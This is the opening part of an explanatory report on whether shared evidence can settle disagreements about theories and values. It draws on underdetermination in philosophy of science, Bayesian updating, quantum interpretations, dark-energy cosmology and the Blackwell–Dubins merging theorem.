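# Whether shared evidence settles values and worldviews

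## The question and the ideas it needs

Two people can have the same evidence and still disagree about what exists, what is right and what is worth caring about. Philosophers have long asked when such a disagreement shows that somebody has made a mistake, and when people can disagree even though they are all reasoning well. The question arises in the philosophy of science, where it concerns rival theories that fit the same observations. It also arises in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and in ethics, where it concerns how to get from facts about the world to claims about what anyone ought to do. More recently, psychologists, social scientists and computer scientists have tested parts of it.

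A dispute over the US minimum wage shows the problem on a small scale. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses bills for the US Congress, estimated in *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) that raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $17 by 2029 would leave about 700,000 fewer people with jobs and about 400,000 fewer in poverty. Bobby Scott, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, concluded that the benefits "far outweigh the potential costs" in *Scott* (2023), a statement released by the Committee on Education and the Workforce Democrats. *The Daily Dish*, the newsletter of the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, said that the minimum wage "flunks as an anti-poverty program". Both cited the estimated fall in poverty, but Scott listed it among the bill's achievements, while the newsletter described it as "only" 400,000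 people.

Real disputants of this kind probably disagree about some of the facts as well. In the notes to its interactive tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, the Congressional Budget Office calls the size of the effects very uncertain, because many studies find that a higher minimum wage eliminates few or no jobs and many others find substantial losses. But suppose two people accept every estimate and every margin of error, including the CBO's finding that such an increase generally lowers average family income slightly while lifting some families out of poverty. They still have to decide how to weigh raises for millions of workers against lost jobs for hundreds of thousands, and the estimates don't settle that. If neither person has any facts wrong, is one of them still making a mistake, and if so, what kind?

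### Evidence, theories and norms

In this report, evidence means the observations, measurements and reports available to a reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) opens with the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's remark that people who try to define evidence find it very difficult. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, lists facts, beliefs, physical objects and experiences among the things that might count as evidence, and notes that different background knowledge can justify different inferences from the same piece of evidence. Two people may share a report but not the knowledge they need to interpret it, which is one reason to be careful about saying that they "have the same evidence".

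A theory is a set of claims that explains evidence and yields predictions, and its ontology is whatever it implies exists, such as particles, genes, minds or perhaps moral facts. A worldview is a much broader set of beliefs about what exists, how the world works and what matters, which a person uses to interpret particular evidence. Someone who already thinks that markets mostly pay people what their work is worth will read a study of the minimum wage differently from someone who already thinks that employers usually have more bargaining power than workers.

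A normative claim is about what is good or right, or what ought to be done or believed, rather than what is the case. *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (Kelly 2006) opens with two questions that show the difference. How far did a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union influence Harry Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan? And was that decision morally justified? A historian with a complete record of Truman's thoughts could answer the first question, but it is not obvious that the record would also answer the second.

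### Underdetermination

Evidence underdetermines a choice between conflicting theories when it is not enough to settle which one to accept. The modern debate goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, but the idea also applies outside physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Anyone who knows only this can tell that the shopper did not buy six oranges, but not whether they bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or another combination that costs $10.

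*Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter from a book that extends the idea to ethics, identifies three features that such cases share, and the fruit example has all three. First, the propositions fall into two classes, one about the evidence (the $10 and the prices) and one about what explains it (the contents of the bag), and you can know everything in the evidence class without knowing the explanation. Second, inference between the classes runs in only one direction, so you can work out the bill from the contents of the bag but not the reverse. Third, the rival explanations conflict, since nobody can have bought both exactly one orange and exactly two.

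That last condition excludes more cases than it seems to. A temperature reading in Celsius does not conflict with the same reading in Fahrenheit. Nor, on some respectable views of the mind, does a psychological explanation of an action conflict with a physiological one. The chapter warns that a clever enough translation might dissolve other conflicts that look radical, and that we may not be in a position to find it. Moral codes raise a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If each verdict tacitly concerns only the society that gives it, and the societies live under different conditions, both verdicts may follow from a principle that everybody accepts. So one has to check that two moralities really differ before asking whether the evidence can decide between them.

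The one-way direction raises a separate difficulty for ethics. A theory of the tides leads us to expect certain observations, but the claim that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive doesn't lead us to expect anything about what lobsters do. Philosophers who look for underdetermination in ethics therefore usually treat moral judgments about particular cases as the data, and ask which moral theories fit them. This is reasonable, but it changes what "the same evidence" means, because two people who agree on every observation may still disagree about those judgments.

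Much underdetermination is temporary. Each of the four possible bags holds a different number of pieces (nine, eight, seven or six), so counting the fruit would show which bag it is. The troublesome cases involve empirically equivalent theories, which make the same predictions about everything observable, so no new observation could ever favour one over the other.

### Four steps at which agreement can fail

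Four steps lead from shared evidence to shared conduct, and people can diverge at any of them: from the evidence to a theory that predicts well, from that theory to an ontology (an account of what exists), from the facts to a norm, and from accepting the norm to being motivated to follow it.

An experiment with chimpanzees shows how the same evidence can fit more than one theory. Researchers placed a hungry chimpanzee between two trainers, one facing it and one turned away, and it consistently begged from the trainer who faced it. This seemed to show that chimpanzees understand that a person has to see them in order to feed them. *Underdetermination in Science* reports the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's reply that the animals might simply have learned that trainers who face them are more likely to hand over food. The two hypotheses would presumably predict different behavior in some situation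 where the chimpanzee had no past experience to guide it, so a cleverer experiment might decide between them.

People who agree on every prediction can still disagree about what exists. As the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, Newton's mechanics yields the same observations whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed, so people who disagree about which is true will make the same predictions. Lobster pain may be a more familiar example. According to Semafor's *England will ban boiling lobsters alive* (2025), the British government's new welfare policy followed a report which argued that crabs and squid feel pain as mammals do, rather than simply responding to damage. Someone could accept every forecast of how a lobster behaves in hot water and still doubt that it feels pain. The two views may not be empirically equivalent, however, since anyone who argues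 for lobster pain from the evidence must think that the evidence favours one side.

Even if everyone agreed that lobsters feel pain, they could still disagree about whether the law should ban boiling them alive. Animal charities applauded the UK government's plan to end the practice, while the politician Nigel Farage called the plan "authoritarian control freakery", as reported in IBTimes UK's *Farage Slams UK's Live Lobster Boil Ban*. The plan states an aim and does not itself change the law, according to The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans*. Farage could make his complaint and still accept that lobsters suffer. He may think that stopping the suffering is not the state's business. The is–ought gap is the claim that no normative conclusion follows from purely factual premises, and philosophers usually trace it to David Hume.

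A hidden disagreement about the facts may well lie behind most such quarrels, and the philosopher Richard Brandt looked for one in fieldwork he published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes what he found. Hopi children in the American southwest sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long, and the adults did not object. Brandt checked for factual beliefs that might explain why this troubled him and not them, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death for what they endure, but his informants held neither belief. He concluded that a "basic difference of attitude" remained.

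The philosopher Richard Boyd disagrees and holds that agreement on non-moral questions would remove almost all disagreement in ordinary moral life. Michele Moody-Adams has a different objection to Brandt. She argues that practices take their meaning from the culture around them, so an outsider cannot be sure that the two sides are judging the same thing. The encyclopedia makes the good point in reply that if this difficulty cannot be overcome, Boyd cannot appeal to observed agreement any more than Brandt can appeal to observed disagreement. Still, Brandt's is only one study, and he could rule out only the factual explanations he thought to ask about. It makes a purely evaluative disagreement plausible but does not show how common such disagreements are.

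The remaining question is how accepting a norm leads someone to be moved by it. May (2012), in *Empirical Work in Moral Psychology*, separates the question of how we form moral judgments from the question of how those judgments influence behaviour. A familiar account of practical reasoning explains why the two might have different answers. On this account, a desire and a belief together cause a further desire. If you want an espresso and believe that the best place for one is the bar on Main Street, you come to want to go to Main Street. Some desires must rest on no further desire, because otherwise the chain would be circular or infinite. If moral judgments are beliefs, then the belief that boiling lobsters is wrong produces no motive until it combines with a suitable desire, such as a desire not to do wrong. A person without such a desire could accept the argument against boiling lobsters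 and still boil one.

Non-cognitivists reject this picture. They hold that moral convictions are attitudes, such as desires or dislikes, rather than beliefs, so judging meat-eating wrong already means being against it. This closes most of the gap between accepting a norm and being motivated to act on it. But if agreeing on a norm means sharing an attitude, the difficulty moves to the earlier step from facts to norms, because it is harder to see how evidence about the world could oblige anyone to agree.

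### What it means to reach the same normative conclusion

"Reaching the same normative conclusion" can mean predicting what other people judge, believing it oneself, or acting in line with it. Brandt's case separates the first two. By the end of his fieldwork he could presumably have predicted what a Hopi informant would think about a captive bird, but he did not think it himself. People can also believe a conclusion without acting on it, as hypocrites do, or act in line with it for some other reason, like a cook who spares the lobster only for fear of a fine.

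Much of the scientific study of morality aims to predict or describe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* uses the term "descriptive" for approaches that characterise human judgments, and someone can do that well without endorsing any of those judgments. A capable reasoner with the same data as humans would have an enormous record of what humans approve of and condemn, so it ought to become good at predicting human verdicts. It would then agree with humans about a fact, namely what humans think. It does not follow that it would share their verdicts, and still less that it would act on them.

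### What it means for evidence to fix a conclusion

People also mean different things when they say that the evidence "fixes" or "determines" a conclusion. They may mean that the evidence entails the conclusion, as the $10 bill entails that you did not buy six oranges. They may mean that the evidence rationally requires the conclusion, so that anyone who reasons well from the evidence will accept it, although it is still logically possible that the conclusion is false. Or they may mean only that people who see the evidence tend to end up believing the conclusion, whether or not they should.

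The philosopher Larry Laudan based an influential objection on distinctions of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that champions of underdetermination show that it is logically or psychologically possible to keep almost any hypothesis whatever the evidence, then draw dramatic conclusions that would follow only if keeping it were also rationally defensible. If you come home to an open balcony door, you could believe that a burglar opened it, took nothing and left without a trace, and no observation would contradict you. But that doesn't make this belief as reasonable as the belief that you forgot to shut the door.

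People can make the same mistake in the other direction. If everyone who studies a question comes to agree, their agreement shows what the evidence tends to produce, and it may result as much from a shared upbringing as from good reasoning. Combining the three senses of "fixes" with the three senses of reaching a conclusion gives the sentence "the evidence fixes our values" nine possible meanings. It is easy to believe that human data tend in practice to produce accurate predictions of human judgments. The claim that the same data rationally require every reasoner to share those judgments is far stronger and needs its own argument.

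Probability theory gives a precise way to describe how evidence bears on a hypothesis. The prior, P(H), is the probability that a reasoner gives hypothesis H before the evidence in question, and the likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of evidence E if H is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability of H once E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over H and its rivals. In the balcony example, H is the hypothesis that your partner came home early. If the door would be open with probability 0.6 when H is true and 0.1 when it is false, then after seeing the door open, someone who began at 50% for H should be at about 86%, while someone who began at 10% should be at 40%. Both saw the same door, agreed on how likely it was to be open in each case, and followed the rule.

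Mathematics can answer, at least under certain conditions, whether more evidence would bring those two together. The report first describes cases from the history of science in which rival theories fitted the same observations, followed by the mathematical answer and the dispute among epistemologists over whether one body of evidence can ever permit two rational conclusions. The discussion of ethics then covers the gap between facts and norms, the possibility that different values fit the same judgments and behaviour, and whether ideal reasoners would agree. The empirical studies come last and include experiments that give many analysts the same data, surveys and structured debates among people who share their evidence, and studies of machines trained on the same data.

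## Scientific theories that fit the same evidence

Nineteenth-century physicists argued about whether light is a stream of particles or a wave, and hoped that an experiment would decide. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. His colleague François Arago seems to have thought that this conclusively refuted the particle theory. At the start of the twentieth century, Pierre Duhem disagreed for two reasons.

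### Duhem's two arguments

Duhem's first argument was that nobody tests a hypothesis in isolation. The claim that light consists of particles does not by itself imply how fast light travels in water. To get a prediction, physicists had to combine it with other assumptions, such as how water acts on the particles and how the rotating mirror in Foucault's apparatus behaves. The result showed that the particle claim or at least one of the other assumptions was false, but not which. A determined defender of particles could have blamed the apparatus, as Tulodziecki explains in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, or said that light particles behave differently when they enter a denser medium.

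In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice responded to a failed prediction of Newton's theory by proposing an unknown planet, and they were right only the first time. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they could have blamed the theory, but they instead questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth should be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed a planet called Vulcan inside its orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

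Duhem still thought that some choices between theories were unreasonable. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory for years and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought that Biot would have lacked "good sense" if he had kept defending it, but admitted that good sense is vague and does not lead everyone to the same conclusion at the same time.

Probability theory can help decide which hypothesis to blame for a failed prediction, a choice Duhem left to good sense. Suppose an astronomer gives Newton's theory a probability of 90% and the claim that there are only seven planets 60%, treats the two as independent, and then observes an orbit of Uranus that is impossible if both are true and equally likely under every other combination. Bayes' rule lowers Newton's theory to about 78% and the seven-planet claim to about 13%, so most of the blame falls on the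 seven-planet claim. This fits the argument in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) that evidence can bear on single hypotheses even when scientists need several of them to make a prediction. But as with the open balcony door, the answer depends on the priors. An astronomer who starts with 60% for Newton's theory and 90% for seven planets will end up at about 13% for Newton's theory.

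In his second argument, Duhem grants that Foucault refuted the particle hypothesis itself and asks whether this proves the wave theory. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true. This doesn't hold for rival hypotheses in physics, because light might be something that nobody has thought of yet. Duhem was right to be cautious, since in quantum theory light has some properties of waves and some of particles, which neither side had in mind.

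The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of underdetermination. Holist underdetermination is the difficulty of knowing which belief to give up when a prediction fails. Contrastive underdetermination is the possibility that the evidence for one theory supports other theories just as well.

A graph can illustrate the contrastive kind. Suppose a quantity measures 0 at time 0, 1 at time 1 and 2 at time 2. The line y = x passes through all three points, but so does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at each of them. A measurement at time 3 would decide between them, since the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. But if the result is 3, multiplying the extra term by (x − 3) gives a new curve that fits all four points. However many measurements are made, infinitely many curves still fit them. Real theories are rarely just curves through points,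 so this doesn't show that they face serious rivals, which would require examining the theories themselves.

### Quine's web of belief

In 1951 W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's first argument from physics to all beliefs. He pictured knowledge as a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. If you expect to see brick houses on Elm Street and don't, you can give up your belief about the houses. You can also decide that you are on another street, that brick does not look the way you thought, or that you are hallucinating. Quine held that people can keep any belief if they change enough others, and that even the laws of logic are open to change.

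Some people do revise their beliefs on something like this scale. Tulodziecki's example is the belief that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals that somebody sprays on purpose. A person who learns how water vapour condenses in cold, humid air can keep this belief by rejecting the meteorology and then deciding that scientists, airlines and regulators are all lying. The person has to give up another belief with each new piece of evidence, but can keep doing so without breaking any rule of logic.

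Larry Laudan's complaint that a revision can be possible without being reasonable applies here. He thinks that the ordinary principles of scientific reasoning exclude most of the revisions that logic allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not quite answer Quine, who regarded those principles as part of the web too. If someone changes the principles along with the theory, the result may be reasonable by the new principles. Quine thought that people prefer to change as little as possible and to keep their theories simple, and he saw no deeper standard of good evidence behind these habits. Still, producing a radically different web that predicts eclipses is much harder than saying that one is possible.

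Even if evidence does not settle which theory to accept, it doesn't follow that scientists' social and political interests must do so, though some sociologists of science have drawn that conclusion. Norton calls their inference the "gap argument" and complains that its users fill the gap with whatever factor they already favour.

### Rivals that no observation can exclude

Philosophers who want to show that contrastive underdetermination is common usually try to construct empirically equivalent theories. The easiest method is to add something undetectable, like the steady drift in van Fraassen's Newtonian example. The drift is undetectable because Newton's laws connect forces with accelerations, and the gravitational force between two bodies depends only on their masses and distance apart. Adding the same constant velocity v to every body changes its position from x(t) to x(t) + vt, but leaves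 all the distances the same. The accelerations don't change either, because the second derivative of vt is zero. Each value of v gives a different rival theory, so there are infinitely many.

The philosopher John Earman finds this example uninteresting, because all the versions agree about what space, time and motion are. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's article on underdetermination, similarly argues that a sensible Newtonian loses nothing by declining to say how fast the whole universe is moving.

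Another method produces a rival to any theory. André Kukla suggested replacing a theory T with the claim that T is false but everything it predicts about observable things is true. He also imagined powerful beings who run an exact copy of our universe on a machine that they sometimes switch off for repairs. No observation could refute these rivals, but Stanford replies that they are just versions of Descartes' evil demon. They cast as much doubt on belief in kitchen tables as on belief in electrons, so they reveal no special problem for science.

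Norton adds that such rivals do not have equal support. The hypothesis that God created the world in 4004 BC, complete with its fossils, implies the same fossils as standard geology. But nothing about the fossils points to 4004 BC rather than 8008 BC or any other date, whereas geologists can use them to work out detailed dates for an ancient Earth.

The most important rival theories come from physics. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs rewrote Newton's theory of gravity so that bodies follow the same paths because spacetime is curved, without any gravitational force. Hendrik Lorentz explained the slowing of moving clocks and the shrinking of moving rods by their motion through an invisible ether, while Einstein's special relativity predicts the same measurements without an ether. General relativity also allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer inside could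 tell apart, even one who lived forever, because light from the parts that differ would never reach the observer.

These examples are serious but few. Tulodziecki points out that a method for producing a rival to every theory yields only sceptical fantasies, while rivals that scientists would take seriously are found one at a time, with no guarantee that the next theory will have one.

### Quantum mechanics

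Quantum mechanics is probably the best-known example of a successful physical theory that leaves people disagreeing about what exists. Suppose a device sends electrons one at a time towards a pair of detectors. The theory describes each electron by a wave function, which gives each possible result a number called an amplitude. Under the Born rule, physicists square each amplitude to get the probability of that result, so amplitudes of 0.6 for the left detector and 0.8 for the right give probabilities of 36% and 64%. If they send through thousands of electrons, they will find roughly these proportions, but they disagree about what happened to any one electron.

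On the standard account, an electron in this state has no definite position until someone measures it. The measurement collapses the wave function, leaving only the part at one detector. The standard account has no exact definition of measurement, which is one reason people have looked for alternatives.

In 1952 David Bohm published a theory in which the electron always has a position. The wave function is also real and steers the electron, so whether the electron goes left or right depends on exactly where it started. The theory assumes that the starting positions follow the Born rule, and its law of motion implies that the positions will still follow it at every later time. So 36% of the electrons reach the left detector, as in the standard theory, but in Bohm's theory the percentage reflects our ignorance of where they started.

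Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the wave function never collapses, and he added no hidden positions. Both parts of the wave function survive, and a physicist who reads the detectors becomes part of it too. In one branch she then sees the electron on the left, and in another she sees it on the right. People later called these branches worlds. If both results are certain to happen, it is not obvious what the 36% is a probability of. Everett's defenders argue that a rational person should still base her expectations on the squared amplitudes, but their critics doubt it. Without this argument, the theory would not predict the observed proportions.

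The three theories don't agree on quite everything. Since Bohm's wave function never collapses, the part that the electron did not follow could in principle still have some effect. Norton quotes Bohm's estimate that this is about as likely as a kettle freezing on a fire. Everett also keeps the whole wave function. If somebody could isolate an entire laboratory and bring its two branches back together, the branches would interfere on Bohm's and Everett's accounts, but not if the first measurement had caused a collapse. Nobody is close to being able to do this. The experiment also would not distinguish Bohm's theory from Everett's, because they use the same wave function and predict the same results as long as Bohm's particles follow the Born rule.

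Collapse theories make different predictions from standard quantum mechanics. In 1986 GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that wave functions collapse at random, whether or not anyone measures anything. A single particle's wave function would collapse only once in hundreds of millions of years on average, but a visible object contains so many particles that one of these collapses would happen almost at once and collapse the wave function of the whole object. Sufficiently large objects could therefore never show quantum interference, however well experimenters isolated them. The collapses should also disturb matter slightly, warming it a little and making it emit faint radiation. Physicists searching for these effects have ruled out some versions of the theory but have not yet detected a collapse.

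Evidence may one day settle whether wave functions collapse by themselves. The choice between one world with hidden positions and many worlds without them looks much harder to settle, and physicists still disagree about it.

### Whether equivalent theories have equal support

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that evidence might still favour one of two theories that make the same predictions. They also doubted that empirical equivalence lasts, because what counts as observable changes as instruments improve, and so do the background assumptions scientists need to derive predictions. For example, Norton remarks that physicists could once have used Bohm's kettle comparison to dismiss any test between ordinary thermodynamics and the theory that heat is the motion of molecules. Such tests became possible when physicists found better cases than kettles.

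Defenders of underdetermination reasonably reply that the problem remains as long as every theory has some equivalent rival whenever we ask whether to believe it, even if the rival is not the same each time. But this reply helps only if such rivals are common, and the shortage of serious examples puts that in doubt.

Laudan and Leplin's second argument is that evidence can support a theory that does not imply it, and can fail to support a theory that does. The hypothesis that coffee cures colds implies that a man with a cold will recover after drinking coffee for several days, but his recovery is no reason to believe the hypothesis, since colds clear up anyway. They also say that Brownian motion, the random jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, supported atomic theory without being a consequence of it. Brownian motion supported statistical mechanics, the wider programme to which atomic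 theory belonged, and so indirectly supported atomic theory. If only one of two equivalent theories belongs to a successful wider programme, that theory may be better supported.

Samir Okasha objects that this relies on two principles that do not work together. The first is that evidence for a hypothesis also supports any broader theory that implies it. The second is that evidence for a theory supports everything the theory implies. A black crow, for example, supports the hypothesis that all crows are black. By the first principle, it also supports the broader theory that all crows are black and coffee cures colds. By the second, it then supports the claim that coffee cures colds, though a black crow is clearly no evidence for that.

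A Bayesian can avoid this result, because seeing the crow can raise the probability of the combined theory without raising the probability of the part about coffee. But then support passes from one part of a theory to another only if the priors link the parts. Laudan and Leplin are surely right that scientists use indirect evidence all the time, but what that evidence supports depends partly on how scientists already believe different claims are connected.

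Norton asks how anyone could prove that two theories make all the same predictions. A theory usually has far too many consequences to list, so the proof must show that the two theories' structures match. If the proof is short enough to fit in a journal article, the structures are probably very similar, and the theories may be one theory in two forms. Physicists came to see Heisenberg's and Schrödinger's original versions of quantum mechanics this way. When one theory has an extra part that doesn't affect any prediction, like Lorentz's ether, physicists have tended to conclude that the part represents nothing real.

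Norton does not claim that they must decide this way, and Lorentz never did. A critic of Bohm can say that the hidden positions are also superfluous, and Norton reports this argument without taking a side. It seems much harder to treat Bohm's and Everett's theories as two versions of one theory, because they disagree about whether there is another physicist who saw the electron on the right.

Many scientists would choose between such theories by asking which is simpler or explains more. Bas van Fraassen regards simplicity and explanatory power as reasons to use a theory, not to think it true. Tulodziecki raises a different problem, which remains even if simpler and more explanatory theories are more likely to be true. Serious rivals usually each have some of these virtues, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. Everett's theory has the fewest laws but by far the most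 worlds. Bohm's has only one world but needs an extra law, and its usual versions involve instantaneous influences that are hard to reconcile with relativity. Someone who wants simple laws and someone who wants few things in the universe will choose different theories, both on grounds of simplicity.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Many philosophers of science find this less worrying than it sounds, because most theories have no known serious rival that is equivalent. Philip Kitcher thinks scientists should worry about a rival when somebody produces one. Kyle Stanford accepts that nobody has shown equivalent rivals to be common, but he thinks the history of science is a better reason for doubt.

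Stanford argues that the rivals don't have to be equivalent forever. It is enough if, whenever scientists decide to believe a theory, some very different theory fits their evidence just as well, even if nobody has thought of it. He claims that this has happened repeatedly. The evidence people had when they accepted Aristotle's account of motion also supported Descartes' later account, the evidence available in Descartes' time also supported Newton's, and the evidence Newton's followers had also supported Einstein's. In each case, scientists had not yet thought of the later theory. Stanford infers that we are probably missing such alternatives now, though he admits that history is only fallible evidence for this.

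His critics question how much we can infer about current theories from past ones. Michael Devitt argues that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to how today's theories will do. Anjan Chakravartty points out that an unknown rival may keep the parts of the current theory that scientists had most reason to believe. Both replies have some force, but someone still has to identify which parts of a theory will last before its replacement arrives, which is harder than identifying them afterwards.

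In the same history, successful predictions have survived better than claims about what exists. General relativity explains falling bodies by the curvature of spacetime instead of Newton's gravitational force, but engineers can still use Newton's equations to plan most space missions. A new theory has to reproduce the old one's successful predictions, at least approximately, but it may completely change the account of the underlying reality.

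### Dark energy and inflation

Cosmology may now contain a kind of underdetermination that the usual replies do not cover. In the standard model of cosmology, the universe's energy is about 5% ordinary matter, 25% dark matter and 70% dark energy, which causes the expansion of the universe to accelerate. Most cosmologists also think the universe went through inflation, an extremely rapid expansion in its first moments. The model fits the observations very well, but nobody knows what dark energy is or what drove inflation.

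Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, apply an idea from the philosopher Brian Pitts. Two theories are permanently underdetermined if they make different predictions but the difference can be as small as you like. For example, one theory may say that a particle has no mass, while a family of rival theories gives it different small masses. Precise measurements can exclude any particular nonzero mass, but if the true mass is zero, they can never exclude all of them. Norton's suspicion does not apply here, because theories that make different predictions cannot be the same theory in different words.

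One simple proposal for dark energy is a field that fills space and changes slowly. A function called the potential gives the field's energy at each value, and the field tends to roll toward lower energy. Two possible potentials are 2 − x²/2 and 1 + cos x, where x measures how far the field has rolled. At x = 0.1 they are nearly equal, at 1.995 and 1.995004, but at x = 3 they are −2.5 and about 0.01. Observations that cover only the early stretch will not reveal the difference. This is roughly our situation, because dark energy began to dominate the universe fairly recently and a field of this kind would not have moved far.

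The two functions lead to very different futures. Wolf and Read compare a "hilltop" potential, which behaves like the first function, with one that behaves like the second. In the hilltop model, the potential eventually becomes negative and the universe collapses, while in the other, the field settles near its minimum and the acceleration ends.

Better data would help with part of this. Cosmologists describe dark energy by the ratio w of its pressure to its energy density, and usually write it as

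w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps the positions of galaxies, favoured a changing dark energy in 2025, with a significance of about four standard deviations. Wolf and Read call the picture far from settled. If the result holds up it will count against a constant, but many kinds of changing field will remain.

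Inflation has a similar problem, because here too the data reveal only a short stretch of the potential. Physicists compare models mainly by two numbers, one for how the early ripples in density vary with scale and another for the strength of gravitational waves from the same period. They have measured the ripples precisely but have not detected the waves. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) reports that a well-known catalogue of inflation models has grown from 118 entries to 283, and says many of them remain viable.

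Butterfield (2014), in *On Under-determination in cosmology*, observed that cosmologists mostly take their general physical theories as given and that the underdetermination usually lies elsewhere. This is true of the simplest dark energy models, which all add a single field to general relativity and so arguably share an ontology. Wolf and Read reply that physicists also want to know how the field behaves and interacts with other things, and that more complicated models would differ in ontology as well.

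They also look for ways to choose between models. A successful link with known physics could favour one model of inflation. The Higgs field is the obvious candidate because physicists already know it exists. In its ordinary form it would have produced density ripples far larger than those observed, but a version that interacts with gravity in an extra way does fit, and it predicts gravitational waves that future experiments might find. For dark energy, they recommend a "common core". Near its starting point, almost any of the simple potentials looks like a constant plus or minus a term in x², so cosmologists could adopt only that form and ignore the other details.

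This approach is sensible for anyone who wants to analyse the data, but it cannot settle whether the universe will collapse, because that depends on the part of the potential that the common core omits. It does not work for inflation, because inflation is over and a complete account also has to explain how it ended and filled the universe with matter.

The word "permanent" may be too strong. In the 1950s cosmologists could not decide between the Big Bang and the Steady State theory, in which the universe has no beginning. By the mid-1960s astronomers had counted distant radio sources, measured helium and discovered faint radiation left over from a hot early universe, and most cosmologists gave up the Steady State. Ferreira and colleagues doubt that the new problems will be settled this way, because cosmological data provide only a handful of well-measured numbers about each unknown component.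 Wolf and Read add that any further signals would be faint, and that finding them would push physicists towards more complicated theories, with even more room for rivals. They do allow for a revolution in what cosmologists can observe, which Laudan and Leplin would expect.

For now, people who share this evidence can agree on much. They can measure the amounts of dark matter and dark energy to within about a percent, and predict how galaxies cluster, without knowing what either substance is. Ferreira and colleagues compare this to knowing the density and viscosity of water without knowing about molecules. Scientific evidence seems to be very good at producing agreement about what we will observe, but less reliable at producing agreement about what exists. In the case of dark energy, two cosmologists could accept every measurement anyone is likely to make and still disagree about how the universe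 will end.

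## Different starting beliefs and the same data

Priya and Quentin know that a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 70% of the time. Priya gives the weighted hypothesis a probability of 10%, and Quentin gives it 90%. They toss the coin 100 times and get 70 heads. The exact sequence they saw had a probability of 0.7⁷⁰ × 0.3³⁰ if the coin is weighted and 0.5¹⁰⁰ if it is fair, so it was about 3,745 times as likely with a weighted coin as with a fair one.

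This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule takes a simple form when we write it in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Priya's odds that the coin is weighted started at 1 to 9, so they end at about 416 to 1, or 99.8%. Quentin's started at 9 to 1 and end at about 33,700 to 1, or more than 99.99%. The tosses narrowed the gap between them from 80 percentage points to less than a quarter of a point.

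Tossing a coin won't settle a disagreement between hypotheses that make the same predictions. Suppose Quentin thinks the coin is weighted, while Priya thinks it is an ordinary coin and an invisible spirit makes it behave exactly like a weighted one. Both hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.7, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however the coin lands. If Quentin starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the weighted coin and Priya starts with 1 to 9, they will still have those odds after a million tosses. The spirit is far-fetched, but someone choosing between Bohm's and Everett's versions of quantum mechanics is in nearly the same position.

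### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when people who start with different probabilities will come to agree. Suppose two people see the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes' rule, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. Then each should be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that their probabilities will grow close and stay close.

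Mathematicians call the condition about zeros absolute continuity. It matters because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. If Priya had given the weighted coin no chance at all, her odds would have started at zero, and multiplying them by 3,745 would have left them there. With a prior of one in a million, she would only have needed more tosses to reach the same odds.

To state the theorem exactly, write P for Priya's probabilities, Q for Quentin's and Eₙ for the first n observations. Their disagreement after n observations is

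dₙ = sup |P(A | Eₙ) − Q(A | Eₙ)|

where "sup" means the largest gap over all events A. These events include claims about the whole infinite future, such as what proportion of tosses will land heads in the long run. The theorem is then:

If Q(A) = 0 whenever P(A) = 0, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1.

In this version, Quentin is certain that their opinions will merge if Priya has ruled out nothing he thinks possible. For Priya to be certain too, Quentin must have ruled out nothing she thinks possible.

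The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio Zₙ, which is the probability Quentin gave to the data so far divided by the probability Priya gave to them. If one person keeps predicting better than the other, this ratio keeps moving. Absolute continuity implies that, with Q-probability 1, it settles at a positive number. Once it has settled, neither person is predicting new data better than the other, so their predictions must be nearly the same. Here dₙ equals the amount by which Priya expects Zₙ still to move, divided by 2Zₙ.

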